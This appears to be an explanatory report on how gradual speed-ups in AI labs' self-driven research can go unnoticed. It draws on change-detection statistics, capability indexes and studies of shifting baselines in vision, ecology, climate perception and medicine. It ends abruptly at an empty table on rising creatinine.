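# Detecting gradual changes in AI-driven research speed that people inside labs can miss

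## AI-driven research speed and what makes a change in it gradual

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results as they build the next generation of models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August the company had said publicly that it did not believe AI was making its research twice as fast as it would be without AI.

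A research organisation can double its pace without the change being obvious on any one day. Secrecy is part of the difficulty. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that enormous acceleration could occur inside companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. But even people with full access to a company's records can misjudge its pace if the change is slow enough and they compare each month with the last.

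The change is gradual because automation spreads a few tasks at a time. Toner and colleagues observe that each new generation of models takes on some tasks that previously needed a person, and that engineering work such as coding has gained the most so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rare record of this from inside a lab. The lines of code an engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 through 2024. The number began to climb in 2025, when models could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when they could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its 2024 level. Claude's share of the merged code rose gradually from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

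Code volume is a poor measure of research speed, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A better measure is *labour uplift*, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output with AI, which the company thought somewhat high. *Research acceleration* is the current pace of AI capability progress divided by its pace in a stated earlier period. It is smaller than the labour uplift behind it because much of research is waiting. If half of a 100-day project is human work and half is training runs that AI cannot shorten, a fourfold uplift cuts the project to 62.5 days, which is a speed-up of 1.6, and no amount of uplift could raise the speed-up above 2.

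Some changes in pace can be dated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures that seems to coincide with the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gradual changes are harder to detect, and the observer's method matters most for them.

### Level, rate and change of rate

The *level* of capability is how good a lab's best model is at a given time. The *rate* is how much that level rises per month or year. A speed-up is an increase in the rate. The invented scores below, on an index that starts at 100, show how the three differ.

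| | Gain per month, Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Gain over the year | Score at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 | 112 |
| Year 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 18 | 130 |
| Year 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 24 | 154 |

The score sets a record every month for three years, so a new record doesn't show how fast the lab is progressing. Each month's gain differs from the previous month's by at most 0.2 points, which is easily small enough to attribute to luck or an awkward test. Yet the lab gains 24 points in the third year, compared with 12 in the first, which is a research acceleration of 2.

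### Steps, drifts and baselines

The table shows a *drift*, a change that builds up over many periods. If the monthly gain had instead jumped from 1.0 to 2.0 between December of year 1 and January of year 2, the change would have been a *step*, or what *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) calls "a sudden shift from one state to another". Both have a *change point*, the time at which the process behind the measurements changes. In both cases it falls at the start of year 2, but with the drift the pace takes another twelve months to reach its new value.

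A step in the level is different from a lasting change in the rate. One unusually strong model might raise the score by five points at once, after which the old monthly gain resumes. Over a short window, the record looks much like that of a lab that has sped up.

Whether a drift is visible depends on the *reference period*, the past period with which someone compares the present. A *fixed baseline* keeps the same reference period, while a *rolling baseline* moves it forward as time passes. A manager at the invented lab who compares each quarter with the one before never sees a rise of more than 20%, and sees no rise from the second quarter of year 3 onward. Comparing each year with the one before helps only for a while. If the pace holds through year 4, the ratios for years 2, 3 and 4 are 1.5, 1.33 and exactly 1. With year 1 as a fixed baseline, they are 1.5, 2 and 2.

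*Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) presents a statistical test for change from a fixed baseline. The test compares a slowly changing average with its mean over an earlier period, and detects when the difference exceeds a threshold that matters in practice. Anyone using it must therefore choose both the baseline period and how much change counts. Published figures are often unclear about the baseline period. Anthropic's essay gives the eightfold rise in code once relative to 2021–2025 and once relative to 2024, although output had already begun to climb in 2025. Even when the baseline is fixed, an unusually slow reference period makes everything after it look fast.

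People also carry baselines in their heads. A *shifting baseline* is the tendency to take recent or first-remembered conditions as normal, so that long-term change goes unnoticed. A *continuous observer*, who sees the process daily and adjusts to each small change, is most prone to it. A *fresh observer* sees the process for the first time or after an absence. Someone who left the invented lab at the end of year 1 and came back in year 3 could compare the new pace with the old one from memory.

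### Late alarms and false ones

Even with the right baseline, someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to declare a change. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the mathematics of this decision, defines a *false alarm* as declaring a change before it has occurred. *Detection delay* is the time between a real change and the alarm.

The invented lab shows why reducing false alarms delays detection. Suppose each measured monthly gain carries a random error, typically about half a point (formally, independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5). A reviewer who knows the old pace of 1.0 raises the alarm the first time a month's measured gain passes 1.5. If the pace never changes, this reviewer raises a false alarm about once every six months. If it drifts upward as in the table, the alarm comes on average in about the third month of the drift. Raising the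 trigger to 2.0 reduces false alarms to about one every 44 months, but delays detection to about the seventh month. The reviewer sees only the measured gain, which a lucky month and a faster lab raise in the same way. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls the impatient reviewer "trigger-happy". Only more or better measurements can reduce both false alarms and detection delay.

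Gradual change worsens this tradeoff because it takes longer to detect. If the invented lab's pace had doubled in one step, the 2.0 trigger would have caught it in about the second month instead of the seventh. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compares abrupt and incremental changes of equal final size and finds that incremental ones take longer to detect at every size, because the evidence builds up gradually. *Fully Functional Weighted Testing for Abrupt and Gradual Location Changes* (2026) cautions that a statistic designed for a step may not have the best power to detect a gradual trend.

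Detection delay also depends on how often new data arrive. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the process changes at sample 500 and the alarm comes 60 samples later, while a more sensitive setting would have raised a false alarm at sample 112. A delay of 60 samples would be two months with daily readings, but five years for a lab that tests one new top model a month.

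### Capability indexes and unreleased models

Real labs have no natural unit of capability. They measure it with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test questions or tasks, each of which can distinguish models only within a limited range. As Ho, Denain and colleagues explain, bad and terrible models both score 0%, and very good and superb models both score 100%. No single benchmark stays useful long enough to show a change of pace over several years.

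A *capability index* joins many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 of them, by Epoch AI's account, and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one. It borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which govern the expected score:

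expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). Fitting all the scores together gives an estimate of each model's capability and a 90% interval around it.

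The scale is set by two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Different anchor values would shift or stretch all scores uniformly, which would not change the ratio between two rates of progress. A scale that stretched high scores more than low ones would change that ratio, so any claim that the rate of progress has doubled depends partly on the assumption that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

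An index of public models also leaves out unreleased models, even while labs are using them to build their successors. Labs often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and they never release some. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that model was for internal use only and scored 1.5 points higher on the company's own index, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that this understates the improvement.

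Leaving out internal models can change the apparent shape of the record as well as its end date. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see Anthropic's recent history as a single jump with the same pace before and after it, but that the internal models rule this out.

Anthropic adapted its index, AECI, from Epoch's ECI. According to the reference notes *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI and ECI scores can't be compared directly because too few results link the internal and public data.

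### Four reasons a change goes unnoticed

People sometimes miss a gradual change because nobody is measuring it. Toner and colleagues note that companies often have little incentive to put resources into collecting this information. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data are mainly capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. People can also miss a change by asking too narrow a question. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. To fill the gap in the data, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking measures that include how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital.

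An existing measure can be too noisy or too blunt to be useful. The same METR review gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because calibrated answers to such questions are known to be hard to get. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had *saturated*, meaning that models scored too near the top to be told apart. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this made the company's "low" risk rating less confident. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Harder tasks and repeated trials help, as does averaging over longer periods, although averaging delays any warning.

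Neither remedy fixes a moving comparison point. Even with perfect data, the manager who compares each quarter with the last would conclude by the middle of year 3 that nothing was happening. This manager needs a reference period that someone writes down in advance and nobody updates for convenience.

People inside a lab may also know about a change and not report it. Toner and colleagues give two reasons why companies withhold information or release it selectively: details of how a lab uses its models may be commercially valuable, and a company may want to support a story that attracts investors. METR could publish its main conclusions in November, for instance, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This problem calls for disclosure rules, or reviewers with a right to see the data and publish what they find, rather than better statistics.

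An outsider usually cannot tell which of the four causes is at work, since under each of them no one reports a change, and more than one may operate at once. Identifying the cause still matters, because a lab that responds to a moving baseline with more surveys, or a regulator that responds to concealment with a more sophisticated alarm, will be working on the wrong problem.

### What each observer can see

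In principle, lab staff have the fullest view, because they use the unreleased models and collectively hold the training metrics, code records and internal test scores. But each person mostly sees one team's part of this, and sees it every day. Even with this access, staff can disagree about what the evidence means. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

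Outside evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them, and the amount varies widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR had 11 weeks for its study of research speed, with access to internal performance data and interviews with roughly 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models itself. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside reviewer with an ongoing position inside a company and employee-like access, would see more than either and would also soon become a continuous observer.

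Regulators have had little information about automated research. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's transparency law for frontier AI do little to reveal indicators of it. Some workshop participants with government experience valued the information companies already gave agencies informally, and strict legal duties could make companies less willing to share. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals, so that officials could follow the trend without exposing any one company's methods.

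The public sees released models, their benchmark scores and whatever else companies choose to publish, usually after a lag. Anthropic's August report, for example, described the situation as of 15 July. Public benchmarks show a good deal about what models can do, but Anthropic concedes that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Independent researchers can fill in a little of what is missing. Chan and colleagues think public sources are enough to estimate research headcount and how companies use their computing power.

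## Experiments on why people overlook gradual change

Some of the clearest controlled experiments on why people miss slow changes concern vision. *Change blindness* is the failure to notice a large change in a scene. Until 2000, every published demonstration hid the change behind an interruption, such as a blink, a film cut or a flash of blank screen. Most researchers assumed that without an interruption, the change would draw the viewer's attention.

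### Scenes that change in plain view

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, removed the interruption. They showed people photographs in which one object faded in or out over 12 seconds, and asked them to click on whatever had changed. The 11 people who watched the fades found 64% of the changes. Another 13, who saw the original picture, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered picture, found 57%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. People who saw only one picture and guessed what might change were right 16% of the time.

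When the researchers swapped the pictures instantly, with no blank screen between them, nine other viewers found 97% of the changes. Making the changes gradual hid about a third of them from people who knew a change was coming and were looking for it. Changes to a larger part of the picture were no easier to find.

Viewers did even worse with gradual changes of colour, finding 31% of them, compared with 41% when the change happened across a blank screen and 92% when it was instant. Simons and colleagues think the fading objects may have been easier to notice because a half-faded chimney is transparent and looks wrong, whereas a car halfway between two colours looks ordinary. These results are weak evidence that a break in viewing helps, because the blank screen's advantage for colour changes only just reached statistical significance, with 12 people in each group, and for objects viewers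 did better with the gradual change.

Simons and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the colour result. People watching a continuous scene may trust that any visible change will draw their attention, so they don't try to memorise how the scene began. People who expect an interruption know that they will have to remember it. On her own initiative, one participant in a pilot study memorised the first image, closed her eyes until the film ended, and then compared the last image with her memory of the first, which served as a fixed baseline.

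Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, tested what happens to memory during a slow change by rotating a natural scene one degree at a time. Participants repeatedly missed the rotation, and often came to accept a considerably different viewpoint as unchanged from the first. When the researchers then turned the scene back to its starting position in one step, people who had missed the whole gradual rotation reliably noticed the change.

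The return to the original view looked like a change to participants because their memory had followed the scene. If they had still been comparing the scene with their memory of the original view, the return should have looked like no change. Hollingworth and Henderson conclude that visual memory is updated to match the current state of the environment even when the person notices no change. Memory then serves as a rolling baseline that the observer doesn't know about. Each new view is compared with a memory that already includes all the earlier steps, so the difference is always small.

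### Inflated estimates and a failed replication

Many accounts of how organisations come to tolerate bad conduct rely on a similar idea about judgement. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) provides its best-known experimental support. Participants looked at pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found it too far off.

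One group of 38 people saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to $14. Another 38 saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The paper reports that the first group approved 52% of them and the second 24%. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%. Its participants then made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. If those figures were sound, they would suggest that the gradual rise changed people's honest perception of the jar as well as their willingness to approve the estimates.

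The finding has not held up. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that a direct replication of one of the studies had not confirmed the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers report the source of the data in papers they wrote with Francesca Gino. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, which failed. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* began a series of posts on evidence of fraud in four of Gino's other articles. Gino has denied wrongdoing.

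*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Welsh and colleagues for the suggestion that gradual change makes it easier for people to excuse their own conduct. That is not evidence that reviewers overlook gradual change in someone else's conduct. The slippery slope may still exist, but this experiment no longer supports it.

### Categories that follow recent examples

People can also lose track of a change because the words they use to describe it shift in meaning. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, 50% of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, that share fell in stages to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they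 had earlier called not blue, while the students whose mix stayed the same did not.

The shift occurred even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become less common. In a further study with 91 students, telling participants to be consistent didn't reduce the shift, but offering $10 to each of the five most consistent participants reduced it by about 30%, as measured by the coefficient in the study's statistical model. The researchers found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical.

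Gradual change does not seem to be what widened participants' category of "blue", although people often cite this work alongside experiments on gradual change. When the researchers cut the share of blue dots abruptly for some participants, the category widened just as much as when they cut it in stages, because it depended on the recent mix of examples.

When blue dots became more common instead, participants became stricter about what counted as blue. This result is the relevant one for a process that is speeding up. By analogy, staff at a lab where rapid advances have become routine might reserve the word "rapid" for ever larger ones.

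One explanation is *range-frequency theory*, which holds that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the smallest and largest examples they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. The invented lab from the previous section shows how judging by rank alone could mislead. At the lab's original pace of 1.0, a measured gain of 1.5 is larger than the gains in about five months out of six. Once the pace has reached 2.0, the same gain is larger than those in only one month out of six. A manager who judges by rank would call a month with that gain fast in year 1 and slow in year 3.

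Some later tests have reproduced the effect, but it depends on conditions that the original experiments did not vary. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered online version that analysed data from 51 people. Without feedback, the category "blue" widened as in the original experiments. When participants learned after each dot whether their answer was correct, the effect reversed, and they called fewer dots blue as blue dots became rare.

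Feedback moved people's standard in the other direction rather than keeping it stable, while their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had started with feedback kept their stricter standard after it stopped, and the original effect did not appear.

*'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* reports a small version of the original effect in judgements of what counts as mental illness. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies that found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which is hard to explain if the effect is a general rule of perception. They also trained a simple neural network on a changing mix of examples, and it favoured the category that had become more common, the opposite of what people do without feedback. The network had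 learned from correct answers, so its behaviour resembles that of Lyu and colleagues' participants who received feedback.

### Signals and the systems that produce them

Even with better memory and stable categories, people would still have to decide what a new observation means. Cade Massey and George Wu studied this in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). Participants saw a series of red and blue balls drawn from a source that began with mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance of a permanent switch to a source with mostly blue balls. After each ball, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened. They knew the colour mix of both sources and the chance of a switch, which the researchers varied between conditions.

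Because the rules were known, there was a correct answer to compare with. Let *q* be the chance of a switch before each draw, and let *d* be how many times likelier a blue ball is after the switch than before it. If the odds that the switch has happened are O, then after one more blue ball they become:

new odds = d × (O + q) / (1 − q)

The table applies this formula to four illustrative settings. In the noisy settings, 40% of balls are blue before the switch and 60% after it, so *d* is 1.5. In the precise settings, the shares are 10% and 90%, so *d* is 9. The chance of a switch is 2% per draw in the stable settings and 20% in the unstable ones.

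| Setting | Probability of a switch after one blue ball | After two in a row | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, noisy | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| Stable, precise | 16% | 65% | 95% |
| Unstable, noisy | 27% | 52% | 71% |
| Unstable, precise | 69% | 96% | over 99% |

The same blue ball is very weak evidence in the first row and nearly decisive in the last. Massey and Wu found that people adjusted too little for this difference. They called this error *system neglect*, meaning that people attend mainly to the latest signal and too little to how noisy the signals are and how often the system changes. For example, answering 30% after the first blue ball in every setting would be about right in the unstable, noisy one, ten times too high in the stable, noisy one, and less than half the correct value in the unstable, precise one. Accordingly, people over-reacted most often when the system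 was stable and the signals were noisy, and under-reacted most often when the system was unstable and the signals were precise.

Their task used a sudden switch, so applying the result to gradual change requires an extra inference. In the invented lab, the pace rises from 1.0 to 1.2 in the first month of the drift. A measured gain of exactly 1.2 is only 1.08 times as likely at the new pace as at the old one, so it is weaker evidence than a ball from the noisiest source in the table. Once the pace reaches 2.0, a measured gain of 2.0 is more than seven times as likely at that pace as at 1.0. If system neglect carries over to gradual change, the same staff would overreact to the evidence from the first few months and underreact to the stronger evidence from later months.

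### From minutes in the laboratory to months in a company

Participants in the vision experiments watched for seconds or minutes and relied only on sight and memory. AI researchers work on a system for months and can look up its old test scores. They may miss a change in the rate of improvement, which a photograph cannot show. The exact detection rates from these experiments therefore do not indicate how often lab staff would miss a speed-up.

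Memory updating is more likely to carry over, but only where people rely on memory. A dated record of last year's scores does not change as staff get used to new ones, but it helps only if someone looks at it. A dashboard that shows only the last three months restores the rolling baseline. Hollingworth and Henderson returned people to the first view, and a lab could do something similar by giving staff last year's model for a day. Staff would probably notice the difference in capability at once. A lab can't recreate the old rate of improvement this way, so staff can recover it only from records.

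When a lab asks staff for judgments in words, such as whether a result is a major advance or whether AI now helps "substantially", the meanings of those words may shift over time. Staff rarely learn whether their answers were right, so they are more like the participants who received no feedback. The results of Levari and colleagues suggest that warning staff about the bias would not be enough. Asking for a number on a fixed scale would leave less room for meanings to shift, although staff also make errors when estimating how much AI helps.

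Of all these findings, system neglect is the most likely to apply in a lab, because it is a mistake in interpreting data rather than a result of having none. Massey and Wu's participants made this mistake even though they knew exactly how noisy and how changeable their system was, whereas lab staff have to estimate both. More data would reduce the noise, but it would not by itself show staff how much weight to give the next result. The error can also run in either direction, so a lab whose tests are noisy and whose pace seldom changes risks declaring a speed-up too early as well as missing one.

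None of these experiments lasted for months, and gradual change could be harder or easier to notice over longer periods. People's memories have more time to adjust, but people also take holidays and change jobs, and may return with an older standard intact. Evidence on norms that shift over years has to come from the field, where ecologists and doctors have looked for it.

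## Shifting baselines in ecology and medicine

The term "shifting baseline" comes from fisheries science. In a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and took those as normal in turn. If a stock halves during each of three successive careers, every scientist records a loss of half, although the stock has lost seven-eighths of its fish overall.

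### What older fishers remember

Pauly supported his argument with a few stories. Ten years later, researchers tested it with numbers in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They asked 108 fishers from three generations which species and fishing sites had once been plentiful but were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive. The researchers found no sign that the losses had slowed for the younger generations.

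Some of this gap would appear even if the sea had never changed. A fisher with fifty years at sea has had many more chances of an extraordinary day's catch than one with five, and more time to see a favourite site fail. Career length seems unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference on its own.

Studies elsewhere have found similar differences. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) describes scientists' interviews with people up to 77 years old on the island of Maio. Young fishers and fishmongers did not fully realise how far catches and the size of the largest fish had fallen since the 1970s. In Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* found that 73% of the older fishers who used beach nets regarded one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners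 believed that it was naturally rare in the region. A recruit who joins an AI lab in its fastest year could similarly assume that labs have always worked at that speed.

### Generational and personal amnesia

The young fishers never saw the old abundance. In *Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in conservation*, Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009) call this *generational amnesia*, in which knowledge disappears because younger people don't know about past conditions. In *personal amnesia*, people forget what they themselves experienced and come to believe that past conditions were the same as today's.

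Papworth and colleagues set two conditions for identifying a shifting baseline. The environment must have changed, and people's perceptions must be consistent with the data on that change. If the environment hasn't changed, an old fisher's talk of better catches might be nostalgia. Perceptions must be checked against the data because young and old might disagree for reasons unrelated to what each has lived through, such as fishing in different waters. If both conditions hold and perceptions differ with age or experience, generational amnesia is a likely explanation. Personal amnesia is likely when people describe the present correctly but wrongly believe that the past was the same.

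*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020; summarised in Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome*, 2020) looked for both generational and personal amnesia in a large online survey about ten British bird species. Each generation appeared to use a different baseline to judge how common the birds were, but only a few participants showed personal amnesia. Generational amnesia also seemed to affect support for conservation. Older participants were more likely to know how house sparrows and tree pipits were declining, and more likely to support conserving them.

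The kind of amnesia to expect in an AI lab depends on its staffing. If researchers stay for years, they have all worked through the slower period, so the lab can lose the old standard only if their own memories change. Personal amnesia is the closer model for such a lab. It resembles the memory updating that Hollingworth and Henderson found with slowly rotating scenes. Generational amnesia is the closer model for a lab that hires fast. If headcount doubles every year and nobody leaves, three-quarters of the staff will have no experience of a slow period two years after it ends.

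The two problems need different remedies. Long-serving staff need to see dated records of their own work. New staff need someone to tell them the old pace, and long-serving staff can do that only if they remember it. Field evidence is much stronger for generational amnesia, so the concern about long-serving staff rests mainly on laboratory experiments.

### How long unusual weather stays remarkable

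Researchers studying how a population's sense of normal shifts within a few years need to know what people thought at the time. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter for this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected 2.18 billion posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, used a word list to identify those about the weather, and counted them by county and week.

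The researchers used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 for each county and each week of the year as a fixed baseline. They then estimated how the number of weather posts depended on the current departure from that baseline and on the departures in each of the previous 15 years, controlling for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, the researchers could separate the effect of repeated exposure from nationwide trends.

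When a cold season was unusually cold, people at first commented on the weather more than usual. In counties that had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, they no longer did. Temperatures seemed ordinary when they resembled the weather of two to eight years earlier, and the weather of two to four years earlier mattered most. Unusual heat in humid places became unremarkable even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

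Moore and colleagues turned these results into a formula for the temperature that people treat as normal in year *y*:

normal(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

Here T is the temperature in a given year, and the weights w₂ to w₈ add up to 1. The researchers applied the formula to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions 21st century. The country becomes much hotter compared with a fixed average from around 1981 to 2010, but each year is only slightly warm compared with the moving normal, and on average 26% of years are cooler than people would expect.

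People might post less about unusual temperatures because they have adapted to them, with better heating or different habits. To test this, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures were still associated with more negative posts after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them, so adaptation is unlikely to explain the decline in posts about the weather.

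People may remember the older weather well but have nothing new to say about it, so a fall in comments does not show that they have forgotten. The study also did not test whether storms and floods, which are more noticeable than average temperatures, become unremarkable in the same way. A company that expects its staff to speak up if research accelerates would get no warning whether they forgot the earlier pace or lost interest in the change.

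The five-year figure may not carry over to AI labs. A lab's pace could double in much less time, and staff who adjusted as slowly as the Twitter users would still have their old standard when it did. But each week of the year comes only once a year, so the Twitter users adjusted after about five repetitions. If adjustment depends on the number of repetitions, staff who see a new model every month or two could adjust within a year. The weather data can't show whether elapsed time or the number of repetitions matters.

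### A gradual trend shown as yes or no

People may notice the same slow change more readily when it is shown in another form. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong correlations with time.

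The 387 people who saw the lake data rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for the 379 who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. With real records from five lakes, the average ratings were 7.8 for the lake data and 6.7 for temperatures. In another experiment, adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the difference.

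Part of the explanation seems to be that yes/no data appear to shift suddenly. In a further experiment with 392 people, every graph came from a process that changed at a constant rate, yet 73% of those who saw the yes/no lake data reported a change point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who reported a change point also rated the impact of climate change higher.

Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in a statistical model that searches for change points. Temperatures vary from year to year, and the model can attribute a slow rise to that variation. Yes/no data have no separate measure of spread, so the model attributes a growing number of ice-free winters to a change in the underlying rate. When the researchers set the variation in the model lower than it really was, the model located change points more sharply in the temperature data too.

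The invented lab, whose pace drifted from 1.0 to 2.0 points a month during year 2, shows how such a display might work for research speed. If someone marked each month "yes" when its measured gain was above 1.5, about 2 months would get a "yes" on average in year 1, 6 in year 2 and 10 in year 3. The speed-up is easy to see in those counts, partly because the threshold never changes. But someone might conclude from the row of marks that the lab suddenly sped up in the middle of year 2, even though the drift began that January.

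The experiments also do not show whether yes/no displays make people more accurate, because participants rated how large an impact seemed and there was no correct rating to compare with. Emotion explained some of the effect when the trend was weak, since a lake that no longer freezes means more to people than a temperature does. Participants also saw 80 years of data at once, whereas lab staff receive results one at a time. Nobody knows whether the effect would wear off with repeated viewing. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph together where possible, which would also suit a lab.

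### Parents' judgement of their children's weight

In one medical study, researchers could compare people's perceptions with direct measurements. *Generational Shift in Parental Perceptions of Overweight Among School-Aged Children* (Hansen, Duncan and colleagues, 2014) used two periods of a large American health survey, 1988–1994 (2,871 participants) and 2005–2010 (3,202 participants). Parents of children aged 6 to 11, mainly mothers, said whether they considered their child overweight, underweight or about the right weight.

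Parents of overweight children were 24% less likely in the later period to recognise that their child was overweight (95% confidence interval 13% to 33%). *Change in Misperception of Child's Body Weight* (Duncan, Hansen and colleagues, 2015) found a 30% fall in recognition among parents of preschool children, after adjusting for the children's measured weight.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that parents compare their child with other children. According to The Jordan Times, the researchers thought this comparison probably matters more to parents than a doctor's growth charts. If other children have become heavier too, the comparison hides the change.

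Education Week (2014) reports two other explanations that the researchers considered. Some parents may have been confused about what "overweight" means for a child, and others may have been reluctant to admit it because of stigma. If stigma grew between the two periods, parents could have become less willing to report the problem even if they recognized it just as well. Staff surveys at an AI lab have the same weakness, since an answer of "no change" may reflect a moved standard or an unwillingness to report a change. The parents also differed between the two periods, so the results cannot show whether any individual's standard moved.

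### A slow rise in creatinine

A diagnostic rule can also miss slow change if it uses a recent baseline. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so a rising level suggests that they are filtering less. An international guideline group called Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO) defines *acute kidney injury*, a sudden loss of kidney function. In the version that BMJ Best Practice gives, a patient has it if any one of these is true:

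- creatinine has risen by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours;
- creatinine has risen to at least 1.5 times its baseline, and the rise is known or presumed to have happened within the previous seven days;
- the patient has passed less than 0.5 mL of urine per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

Consider an invented patient with normal urine output whose creatinine starts at 0.80 mg/dL and rises by 0.04 every day.

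| Day | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Rise over 48 hours | Multiple of the value 7 days earlier | Multiple of the day 0 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
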